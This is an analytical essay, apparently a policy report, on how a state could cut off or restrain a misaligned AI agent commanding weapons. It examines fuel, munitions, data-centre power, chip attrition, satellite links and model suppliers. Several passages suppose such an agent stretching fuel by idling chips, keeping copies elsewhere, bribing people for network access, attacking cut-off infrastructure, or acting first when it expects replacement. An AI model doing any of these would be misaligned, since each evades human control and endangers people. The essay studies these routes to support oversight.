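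These trials are good evidence that a marine diesel can run for a month untouched, but weaker evidence that a ship can. The last trial took place at a truck maker's site in Utah, where the engine was not exposed to waves or salt air. Testing there lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, although the run itself was 30 days. NAVSEA does not explain whether preparation or failed attempts took up the rest.

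The six 30-day runs also provide little evidence about longer periods. If no engine failed and the six models are treated as one, those 180 engine-days rule out only a failure rate worse than about one every 60 days, at 95% confidence. Serco, which built Defiant, is aiming for 90% reliability over a year at sea, according to one of its engineers in Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*. That target corresponds to about one disabling failure every nine and a half years of running. Proving it with the same confidence would take about 28 ship-years without a failure.

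Congress has since tried to attach the test to individual contracts. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* quotes the December 2025 negotiated text of the 2026 defence bill. Under that text, contracts for medium and large uncrewed ships would have to require 720 continuous hours of operation without any repair to key systems, and the Navy could not accept a ship until it had passed. Another clause would limit the first batch of a new class of attack craft to ships with no provision for a crew. The state could not easily put engineers aboard such a ship for a long mission, even if it wanted people near the controls.

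Defiant has not yet shown that it can run unattended for anything close to a year. Engineers modified it over the winter of 2025–26 to make it more reliable, and in March 2026 its navigation and machinery-control software was still in acceptance trials. In May the Office of Naval Research gave the company Hyliion a contract to test a new type of generator on the ship, according to Naval Technology. In November Arc Boats announced that it was building the ship's "self-healing" electrical system, which is supposed to find and fix faults by itself and let operators start high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to need a technician. The ship needs these parts to run unattended, and designers are still replacing them.

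The best-supported estimate of how long a ship can run without maintenance is about 30 days, and it covers only the engines. By coincidence, Defiant's fuel would last about as long at 9 knots.

Refuelling at sea still takes people, though fewer than before. On 11 September 2026 the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled Seahawk, an older uncrewed ship. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) reports that people had to board Seahawk to do this, which is risky for them. In September 2025 DARPA tested a method that avoids that risk. A team passed a line to Defiant, connected a refuelling probe and pumped water instead of fuel, with nobody aboard Defiant. The supply ship still had a crew. If the method becomes routine, sailors will no longer have to board a drone to refuel it, so they will have fewer chances to inspect it or switch it off, though they will still be able to refuse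 it fuel.

Machines on land may need mechanics sooner. Beaumont, writing as an Australian Army colonel in *Sustaining Machines* (2021), judged that many battlefield robots were "brittle" and broke down easily, and that aircraft and ships did better. That judgement is now five years old and may be out of date. Beaumont's comparison with the American M1A1 Abrams tank is still useful, because it shows that a machine with fewer operators can depend on more people behind the front. The army wanted a tank that needed fewer people and less maintenance. Crews found the Abrams simple to operate, but repairing it took the manufacturer's help, new test equipment and new technical specialists.

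### Fuel for months and missiles for one fight

Energy and ammunition run down differently. A ship on patrol can slow down to save fuel, and a solar aircraft recharges each day. Missiles may sit unused for months and then all be fired within a few minutes.

TWZ reports that the US Navy fired a missile in 2021 from a launcher on the deck of the uncrewed ship Ranger. If a ship like Defiant carried four such missiles, it could patrol for a month on one tank of fuel but fire only four times. Armed aircraft trade endurance for weapons, which add weight and drag. A full load cuts a Reaper's endurance to about 14 hours.

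Reloading takes people and heavy equipment. The SM-6 missile that Ranger fired weighs about one and a half tonnes. Many warships carry such missiles in upright tubes, and a crane has to lower each one into place. The US Navy first demonstrated this on the open sea in October 2024, with sailors doing the work. The people who load the missiles therefore have considerable power over any agent that has to keep fighting.

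Cutting off supplies does much less to restrain an agent that already carries what it needs. If a misaligned agent needs three missiles to achieve its aim and its ship has four, refusing to reload the ship does not stop it. The agent can also wait with a full launcher for as long as its fuel lasts. Munitions therefore last for a number of attacks rather than a number of days, and the only way to reduce that number is to issue fewer weapons. A state might arm its uncrewed ships only for missions that require weapons, but the ships would then be slower to respond to a surprise attack.

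A ship that has run out of missiles can still find targets for other weapons, jam radios or block a harbour entrance. Defiant weighs 240 tonnes without cargo and can reach about 20 knots, so it could also do damage by ramming.

### What stops a data centre first

A planning agent in a data centre loses its outside network connection faster than any other supply. If engineers disconnect the building, the model keeps computing, but its orders no longer reach anyone, so the agent immediately loses control of any weapon that waits for those orders.

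If coolant stops flowing through a data centre while the power stays on, the chips overheat within minutes, then slow down or switch off to prevent damage. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 80 household heaters, and nearly all of that becomes heat. Large sites therefore put their pumps on backup power. Cutting the water main takes longer to have an effect, because many sites store water and some cooling systems reuse the same water for months.

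A loss of grid power stops the agent more slowly, because data centres prepare for outages. Batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep one to three days' worth. Some newer sites generate their own electricity from gas, so they depend on a pipeline instead of the grid.

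Running a data centre for longer on diesel generators takes a great deal of fuel. A large generator burns about a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it would need daily deliveries of about 600,000 litres, or 20 road tankers. A state that controlled the roads could stop them.

A data centre's backup power can depend on people willing to carry fuel by hand. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in October 2012, it knocked out the basement fuel pumps of a building that housed a data centre. The generators were on an upper floor, so staff and customers who wanted the servers to stay on carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs. They could have refused if they had wanted the servers to shut down.

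A capable agent could make its fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. If it kept a tenth of them running, two days of fuel might last almost three weeks, or somewhat less after accounting for lighting, pumps and other fixed loads. A tenth of a large data centre may be plenty for directing a campaign. A state should therefore estimate how long the fuel would last from the least power the agent needs, which may be far below the building's normal use.

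Backup fuel matters only if the state has to cut a data centre's power from outside. Many computer rooms have an emergency switch that disconnects the generators and batteries along with the grid, so anyone who can reach it can stop the machines in seconds. If the state's own people run the building, backup power gives the agent almost no extra time. Its main protection would be a copy running in another building, or staff who didn't believe the order to switch it off.

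### The slow loss of chips

A data centre can run longer without replacement chips than without any of its other inputs. Its backup fuel would run out in hours or days, but its chips fail gradually. If 9% of a centre's 10,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 9,100 would be left after one year, about 8,300 after two and about 7,500 after three. It would take more than seven years to lose half.

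The 9% rate fits the figures Meta published in 2024 about training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, faulty chips caused 148 unexpected interruptions and faulty chip memory caused another 72. Together, these interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or 9% a year. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in all, including some caused by software bugs and bad network cables. Counting every one as a lost chip would raise the rate to 17% a year and leave about 5,700 chips after three years.

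Failure rates in newer papers vary widely. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a cluster of 3,000 chips that at its best went 56.6 hours between failures, or about 5% of chips a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running after hardware breaks, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's clusters. At IBM's rates, if every failure were permanent and took out one chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have between 1,600 and 4,800 left after three years.

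Some of this spread comes from counting different things. An interruption in Meta's log might be a chip that worked again after a restart, while many of IBM's failures needed a repair by the vendor. Technicians on site can fix most of these faults in a few hours or days. Without technicians, even a loose cable can put a chip out of use, just as a burnt-out circuit would. The 9% example is therefore probably optimistic for an abandoned data centre.

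Even well-staffed centres need spares. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips. From that record, Cui projected that a large system would need 5–20% more machines than its work required, to cover failures. The weakest part of the chip hardware was a small processor that manages the rest of the chip. Memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the chip hardware, but in Meta's log it was the second most common cause of interruptions, so it is hard to predict which part will wear out first.

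Losses also depend on how the chips are grouped into servers, which often hold eight each. If each chip has a 75% chance of surviving three years, a server has only about a 10% chance of keeping all eight. If one dead chip made its whole server useless, the 10,000 chips would shrink to about 1,000 in working order. Software that works around the dead chip keeps the other seven in use. *ReviveMoE* describes software intended to restore services without waiting for the failed hardware to come back. Companies build such software to avoid interrupting service to customers, but it would also help an agent keep running after repairs stop.

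Training a new model is far more fragile than running an existing one, because training ties thousands of chips into a single job that one broken part can halt. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between AI chips, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the first failure would come in less than half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

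When hardware fails during training, engineers restart from a saved copy of the work. Meta had to restart more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours, when it trained OPT-175B on 992 chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, often only those in a single server. Many copies can run side by side, so a broken part stops only one of them. Without technicians, an agent would therefore lose the ability to train a successor long before it lost the ability to act.

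Network equipment wears out slowly too. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month, as did 0.051% of the switches next to them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. With no repairs, about 2% of the links would have failed after three years. These failures would keep interrupting a training run but would hardly affect separate copies of a finished model.

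An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that an AI chip works for five to seven years. It argues that an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the replacement chips. This dependence is real, but it does little to help a state restrain its agent if the agent needs only a week to act. A commenter objected that the essay's author hadn't tried to work out how an AI might solve these problems. An AI with years to work on them could make a lot of progress.

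### A model on board or at the end of a link

A weapon that carries its own model needs no data centre or communications link, but the model has to be less capable because a weapon has much less room, power and cooling than a data centre.

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 130 watts. The 120-kilowatt cabinet has about 13,400 gigabytes. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit in that memory. Each parameter takes half a byte in a common compressed form, so Thor can hold at most about 250 billion parameters. The largest openly available models already had a trillion in 2025.

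Thor, the smaller computer, is also slower. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), it has to read from memory all the parameters the model uses for that token. Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so with a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 35 gigabytes, it can produce about eight tokens a second. An agent that wrote out 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each decision would take more than ten minutes to decide. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token are faster, but the cabinet can still read its memory about 2,000 times as fast as Thor.

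Even Thor draws too much power for a small drone. The Mavic 3's 77 watt-hour battery lasts 46 minutes in flight, an average draw of about 100 watts. Adding a computer drawing 130 watts would cut the flight to 20 minutes, before counting the computer's weight. Drones therefore carry less powerful chips. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U, the drone that CSIS ranks closest to full autonomy, contained a Jetson Orin, from the generation before Thor. Such a chip can pick out vehicles in a video or compare the ground below with stored pictures, but it can't run anything like the models that plan operations from a data centre.

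Small models recover some of the lost capability as they improve. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matched the leading models from about a year before. Those cards draw several hundred watts, so a drone with less power available would have to run a model that is further behind. A drone without a link would also lose the reports from hundreds of sensors that a networked planning agent can combine, leaving it with only its own cameras and whatever its operators loaded before launch.

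These limits largely don't apply to ships. The new generators for Defiant would supply 800 kilowatts, so one 120-kilowatt server cabinet would take 15% of their output, and seawater could cool it. Running the cabinet for 30 days would burn about 18 tonnes of diesel, and the ship can carry 60 tonnes of payload. A ship of this size could in principle run a model as capable as one in a data centre, without a communications link. It could then keep running the model for weeks after supplies stopped, whereas a planning agent on land would lose contact with its forces as soon as someone disconnected its data centre.

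The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the US Navy to ensure that uncrewed ships can operate autonomously when communications and navigation signals are degraded or unavailable. Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) reports that the committee passed the bill, which was still a long way from becoming law. In October 2026 the Navy sent an uncrewed ship to sea with an aircraft carrier's strike group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the problem of what drones would do if they lost the ship controlling them.

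Militaries would probably put a large model in a data centre or on a command ship and smaller models in the weapons. If the large model became misaligned, cutting the link would separate it from its weapons at once. The weapons would keep moving, and their smaller models would act on the last orders they received. The smaller models would be worse than the large one at carrying out a complicated plan, and might be worse at recognising that the plan had changed.

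## What happened when suppliers restricted drones and military AI

In 2026 suppliers twice restricted the satellite link that drone crews in Ukraine rely on. In February SpaceX shut Russian troops out of Starlink, and in October a speed limit appeared on Ukrainian drones that use Starshield, the military version. The two events show how much a force can depend on one input and how fast it can replace it. But people flew these drones and commanded the units that lost their connection, so the events give no evidence of what a misaligned agent would want or whether it would yield to a threat.

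Starlink's satellites orbit low, so signals arrive with little delay, and a terminal small enough to mount on a drone can carry live video. A pilot can then steer the drone from far away over a link that is hard to jam. The Insider's *No connection* puts the number of terminals in Ukraine at about 200,000, only half of them supplied through official channels. A few thousand use Starshield, which runs on the same satellites with stronger encryption.

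### February: SpaceX shuts out Russian users

SpaceX did not sell Starlink in Russia, so Russian soldiers used terminals that middlemen had imported through other countries and registered under other people's names. Evidence of this emerged in 2024. By late 2025 Russian crews were fitting terminals to strike drones and hitting targets up to 250 km behind the front, according to The Insider. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) puts the distance at 80 km. On 27 January 2026 one of these drones reportedly struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing six people.

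The Ukrainian army relied on Starlink even more than the Russian army did, so SpaceX had to tell the two groups of users apart rather than switch off service over the whole battlefield. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection when they moved faster than about 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through Delta, the battlefield software, and civilians registered theirs at government offices or on a state website.

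Unregistered Starlink terminals were cut off on 5 February, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, a bulletin from the Warsaw research institute OSW. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reports that some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered also lost service, and that officials updated the list of registered terminals only once a day. To cut off one misaligned agent on a shared network, a state would likewise have to know which terminals the agent used and stop it from registering new ones.

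Russian war bloggers complained at once. One wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen to its 2022 level, and another that most command posts had no video. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called the restriction a disaster for the Russians and said assaults had stopped in many areas. Russia's deputy defence minister said the drone forces were as effective as before. All of them had reasons to exaggerate, since the bloggers wanted better equipment for the troops and the officials wanted to raise or protect morale.

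The Ukrainian General Staff's daily counts are weak evidence for the claim that assaults fell. They show 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But Russian attacks averaged about 180 a day across January and February, so 1 February was exceptionally violent and the following week was close to normal. The fall also began three days before the date OSW gives for the cut-off.

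Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions in less than a week, The Insider reports, citing calculations based on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. That made the advance Ukraine's most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. A more cautious estimate is 49 square kilometres, and some Ukrainian sources said Russia had never captured some of the towns counted as retaken.

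NATO officials credited the Starlink cut-off for these gains, but Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area. OSW records that in the same days Russia captured the town of Shakhove and advanced towards Sloviansk, although its units there had lost Starlink too. If the cut-off had been decisive by itself, Russia should have struggled along the whole front. More likely, the cut-off gave Ukraine an opening where it had already gathered troops.

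Russia also damaged its own communications on 10 February, when its internet censor slowed Telegram, the messaging app many Russian units used to send coordinates and share drone video. This probably made the disruption worse, but it cannot have caused Ukraine's attack, which began on 8 or 9 February.

The clearest effect was on drones flown over Starlink, whose pilots lose control as soon as the terminal disconnects. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, had regularly published videos of strikes far behind the Ukrainian front, but The Insider found none after the start of February. Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted* reports that Rubikon kept posting about strikes along the front but stopped saying where they were. The unit may have withheld the locations for secrecy, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya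 drones that had been attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

### How Russian units replaced the link

Units on the ground had more alternatives. They returned to radios and field telephones, laid cables and set up chains of Wi-Fi relays. On 9 February, four days after the cut-off, Beskrestnov announced that Russia was supplying the front with large numbers of its own terminals, which connect to the Yamal and Express satellites. For drones, Russian units made more use of mesh networks, in which each radio passes on its neighbours' signals.

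The replacements were much worse. Yamal's satellites orbit far higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. Soldiers complained that they needed internet access to get the code for setting up the dish, and that wind or snow knocked it out of alignment. The connection could carry messages but not live video. The dishes were also large, and a Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that they often gave away the positions of command posts.

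Other Russians tried to get back onto Starlink. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and Ukraine's prisoner-of-war agency said they also pressured the families of captured soldiers. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers ran fake registration services, which collected almost $6,000 in fees and the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

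An AI agent that had lost its link could also try to bribe or deceive someone entitled to register a terminal. It would again risk asking the wrong person and revealing its location. A list of approved users therefore restrains an agent only to the extent that the people on it resist bribery and fraud.

Within weeks of the cut-off, a Ukrainian drone brigade commander told the BBC's Ukrainian service that Russia would probably spend about six months looking for an alternative to Starlink. Kolomychenko expected slower communications and poorer coordination, but not a collapse of command.

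How long a force takes to replace an input therefore depends on how good the replacement has to be. Russia needed about four days to begin supplying a basic connection and perhaps six months to find one comparable to Starlink. The basic connection might be enough for an AI agent. Drone pilots need live video, but a planning agent that sends written orders to weapons with their own guidance needs very little data. A cut-off that grounded Russia's Starlink drones might only slow such an agent down.

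SpaceX made no demand of the Russian army, so the February cut-off was a case of denial and did not test coercion. It also provoked threats against the supplier. Vladimir Solovyov, a Russian television host, suggested attacking the satellites or the factories that make Starlink terminals. A misaligned agent in command of long-range weapons might be able to carry out such attacks, so a state has reason to protect the means of cutting the agent off as carefully as it protects the weapons.

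### October: a speed limit on Ukrainian drones

The February speed limit did not affect Ukraine's fast drones because SpaceX exempted special military accounts that run on Starshield. Ukraine has these accounts through an agreement with the US government. Germany pays for them under a contract that lasts until April 2027, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian pilots therefore relied on an American company, the American government and German money. Germany had no evident control over the service despite paying for it.

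On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection in flight. Accounts differ on the speed at which this happened. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, reports that the connection dropped at between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the drone and the unit, and that the threshold rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site, reports that the threshold was 160 km/h at first, fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again.

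The lowest of these figures are close to the limit that already applied to ordinary terminals, as would be expected if the network had stopped applying the drones' exemption. Either a deliberate order or a software fault could have caused that. Kirill Lyukov, a drone specialist at a Ukrainian charity that equips the army, did not rule out a fault at the time, but a fault became less likely as the limit settled at 160 km/h and stayed there for weeks.

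The Starshield terminal disconnects above a certain speed, so the pilot has to fly more slowly or lose control of the drone. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could now fly at only half their former speed. At 160 km/h, a drone takes 75 minutes to reach a target 200 km behind the front, compared with about 38 minutes at 320 km/h, so Russian air defences have twice as long to shoot it down. This may help explain the heavy losses and cancelled missions that two military sources described in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026).

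The limit also weakened Ukraine's air defences. Interceptor drones, which ram incoming attack drones, could no longer catch the jet-powered version of Russia's Shahed. In ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that this would expose power stations before winter.

Ukraine reported a second round of problems in November. In *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026), a Ukrainian official said that "limitations" had risen from 10% to 50% over two days and that every mission failed on the third. The official did not say how many missions there were or what counted as failure. Soldiers who spoke to Cook a few days later described delays and harder work, so it is unlikely that every Starshield mission failed. Nearly all the evidence of damage comes from Ukrainian officials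 and soldiers, who wanted the limits lifted.

The restricted area seems to have shrunk over the six weeks. In mid-October units reported lost connections both along the front and far behind it. In mid-November Zelensky mentioned only the front line and occupied territory. A senior officer told Myronyshena that by 27 November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied land. The limit was still in place on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that NATO could not tell who had imposed it.

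A supplier that can limit a service by speed and place has more options than one that can only switch it on or off. It can hamper one kind of mission while leaving the rest of the army connected. The supplier has less to lose from a partial restriction than from a full cutoff, so its threat to impose one is easier to believe. A state might similarly slow an agent it only suspected of being misaligned, or confine it to one area, during an investigation.

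### Who set the limit

Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) also reports that a senior Ukrainian official had heard the same explanation. Another American official said the president had never made such a request, which left open whether someone else in the White House had. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limits were a matter for the military or the president.

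Five days later CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the limits to a decision by Musk. In an apparent precedent, Musk had reportedly ordered Starlink shut down during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson offensive because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for drone strikes. Ukrainian officials rejected the accusation, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Musk said SpaceX had closed this loophole but denied restricting Starshield. Zelensky said that in November SpaceX denied that any limits were in place and blamed a technical problem, an explanation he did not believe.

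President Trump denied giving the order, doubted that Musk had given it, and said on 22 October that the service was back at full speed. *'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026) reports that the Secretary of State and the Defense Secretary both denied that the administration was involved. It also quotes Beskrestnov, by then advising Zelensky, as saying on 23 October that the limits were still in place.

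The report of a White House order has the most detailed sourcing, but both it and the report that Musk was responsible rely on anonymous officials. Both could be partly true, since an official could have requested the change and Musk could have decided to make it.

Ukrainian crews could measure the limit within hours, but they could not find out who had set it or how to get it lifted, and the American president announced its end while it was still in force. A state that had to cut off its own AI agent would need to avoid this confusion. Its officials would have to know in advance who could give the order, and someone would have to test the agent's connection to confirm that the order had taken effect.

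### Why the refinery strikes continued

The limits came during a dispute over Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries. Trump wanted the attacks to stop and blamed them for high energy prices before the November midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, American envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by the continuing strikes. American officials also threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches.

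On 11 October Trump demanded that both sides stop attacking energy facilities, and Ukraine said it was complying. The Starshield limits appeared on 14 October. Early the next day, after a pause of two or three days, Ukrainian drones set fire to a refinery in Russia's Ryazan region. PBS News' *Ukraine resumes attacks on Russian oil refineries as relations with Trump sour* (2026) reports that the Kremlin denied any pause, and that neither side's account could be checked.

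The refinery strikes did not use the restricted link. Lyukov pointed out that Ukraine's forces had never had Starlink over Russian territory, so the drones that reach refineries must navigate without it. The limits affected interceptors over Ukraine and strikes on occupied land. They could stop the refinery campaign only by harming those other operations enough to pressure Ukraine into ending it.

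If the limits were meant to coerce Ukraine, their timing undermined that aim. Ukraine says it was already observing the truce when they began. In the earlier model, an agent gains from obeying only if it expects obedience to protect its supply, and cutting it off while it is obeying lowers that expectation. Nobody in Washington publicly linked the limits to the refineries or explained what would end them, so Ukraine had no clear offer to accept.

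When Zelensky announced that the truce was over, he complained about the Starlink limits. But he also complained that Russia was still bombing Ukraine's power stations, that allies had withheld intelligence about missiles, and that Trump had agreed to buy Russian diesel. Any of these might have ended the truce without the Starlink limits. Zelensky also spoke of feeling betrayed, and a state should not assume it knows whether an AI agent would react the same way.

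The pressure did not stop the strikes later either. In mid-November, while the limits were still in force, Ukrainian drones damaged two electrical substations in Russia's Rostov region and attacked an industrial zone in Tatarstan, according to ABC News.

The limits look more successful if their purpose was to reduce strikes in areas that Russia controls, which they partly achieved by denial. The officer who spoke to Myronyshena believed that Washington had made a political decision to hamper the system there. The restriction eventually covered only occupied territory, which fits the officer's view but does not prove that anyone intended this from the start.

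Ukraine at first adapted by flying more slowly and cancelling some missions. Onboard guidance and fibre-optic control offer a lasting solution because they remove the need for the satellite link.

### An outage that nobody ordered

A link can also fail by accident. Reuters reported in April 2026 that a worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 had stopped a US Navy test of uncrewed vessels off California for almost an hour. About two dozen boats lost contact with their operators.

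This is mildly encouraging for a state worried about misaligned agents, because one failure stopped the whole group of boats at once and left them drifting. But they drifted because engineers had set them up that way for the test, and boats with a different design might continue the mission.

Accidents like this give the Navy a reason, besides enemy jamming, to want boats that keep going without a link. A second satellite network would be a safer remedy, because it would protect the boats against one company's failure and people could still stop them by cutting both links.

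### When the supplier makes the model

A planning agent needs a model as well as a network, and in the United States private companies make the best models. Early in 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions beyond the law.

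At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic then challenged the designation in court.

Anthropic tried to set conditions on the use of its model, and its customer broke off the relationship. The dispute is good evidence of how a government reacts to a supplier setting such conditions. It does not show what would happen if a supplier withdrew its model in the middle of an operation, because Anthropic did not cut anything off.

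The government argued in court that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour, before or during a battle, if the company believed the military had crossed one of its red lines. Models also need regular updates, and commanders would have to trust each new version.

Anthropic replied that it had no such power. The military's classified copies of Claude run on systems that the government and its cloud contractors control. According to the company, its staff cannot log in to those systems, see what users ask or switch Claude off remotely. The customer must approve any new version before it is installed.

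Anthropic was describing a copy already running, while much of the government's worry was about later versions. A model maker's options depend largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What its maker could do | How long the military could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| On the maker's own servers | Refuse requests or change the model at any time | No time at all |
| On a cloud company's servers, closed to the maker | Withhold new versions and technical help | Until the model is out of date, unless the cloud company also stops |
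| On the government's servers, with its own copy | Withhold new versions and technical help | Until the model is out of date |

A maker also shapes a model's behavior before delivering it. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will still refuse them on a sealed network that the maker cannot access. The customer can test for such refusals, but a subtler change that affected only some decisions would be much harder to find. The government's concern would therefore remain even if Anthropic was right that it had no remote switch.

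The arrangement that Anthropic described reduces safety, because a company that cannot see how its model behaves on a classified network cannot notice if the model becomes misaligned there. The company might know the warning signs better than anyone else, but it would have to rely on military users to report them. In the terms of the earlier model, shutting the company out increases D, the time that the state needs to notice and act.

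On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

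On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The ruling does not settle the engineering dispute, because a government can treat a supplier as a risk without showing that the supplier could reach a model on a classified network.

The dispute also showed how much the military had come to need Claude. The government had publicly called the model's supplier unacceptable, but Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran within hours of the order. If Claude had been misaligned, officials would have faced the same choice between using a model they did not trust and fighting without it.

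### Making models replaceable

One proposed remedy is to make models replaceable. The military would connect its maps, sensor feeds and order systems to a common interface, so that technicians could replace one company's model with another's. It would keep contracts with several companies and have their models approved in advance for the same classified networks. It would also hold its own copy of each model, so that no company could stop its model from running.

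Keeping substitute models ready is difficult. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, and a planning system may contain hundreds of instructions that engineers tuned for one model. Staff who have learnt where that model makes mistakes will not know where the substitute does. Unless the military regularly runs exercises on the substitute, it will discover these differences during the emergency that forced the change.

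Making AI models replaceable would reduce their suppliers' influence over the military. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons has less effect if the Pentagon can get a comparable model from a competitor that does not object. A company could then no longer act as an outside check on how the state uses AI, which some people will see as the main advantage of replaceable models and others as the main argument against them.

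The same change makes it easier for the state to cut off a misaligned agent. In the earlier example, a state under invasion should cut off its agent only if it thought misalignment was more than 40% likely. If a tested substitute could take over within hours and reduced the harm of a cut-off from 40 to 5, that threshold would fall to 5%, so the state could act on an early suspicion.

Switching to a substitute model works only if the substitute does not have the same fault. Competing companies train their models on much of the same text, by similar methods, and sometimes on the output of one another's models, so two models may go wrong in the same way. Switching between them would then appear to fix the problem without doing so. Officials could reduce this risk by choosing a less capable substitute with a different origin, or by keeping human planners practised at making the most important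 decisions.

Routine swaps also increase the danger that an agent expecting to be replaced will act first. Technicians could reduce this danger by making the swaps at irregular intervals and keeping the schedule off any network the agent can read.

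## How human forces behaved when their supplies were withheld

Unlike the drones that lost speed under the 2026 Starshield limits, soldiers can foresee a cut-off and plan around it, and a capable AI agent might too. The closest available evidence of how such an agent would behave is therefore how human forces behaved when their suppliers withheld something. In the five cases below, withholding it took from two weeks to several years to have an effect.

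| Force | What it lost | What followed | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's armed forces, 1965 | American arms, during a war with India | Pakistan accepted a ceasefire | About two weeks |
| Turkey's armed forces, 1975 | American arms, after Turkey invaded Cyprus | Turkey took over American bases and kept its troops in Cyprus | Under six months |
| Iran's F-14 fighters, 1979 | American parts and technicians | A third of the fleet still flew | Nearly seven years |
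| Afghan Air Force, 2021 | Most of its foreign mechanics | Readiness of its Black Hawk helicopters halved | One to two months |
| Wagner Group, 2023 | Some of its ammunition, then the prospect of independence | Mutiny | 13 days after the order that threatened its independence |

### The Afghan Air Force without its mechanics

The United States spent $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces from 2010 but left most of the maintenance to contractors. *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, reports that in March 2020 Afghans did 95% of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they already knew. They did 40% on two light aeroplanes, the C-208 and its armed version, the AC-208, and 30% or less on the other four types. Contractors did all the maintenance on the American Black Hawk, although 152 Afghans held Black Hawk maintenance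 posts on paper.

American policy had deepened this dependence. In 2017 advisers expected the Afghans to be able to maintain their Mi-17 helicopters without help by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing them with Black Hawks, partly in protest at Russia's annexation of Crimea and partly because Russian spare parts were hard to get. The change delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

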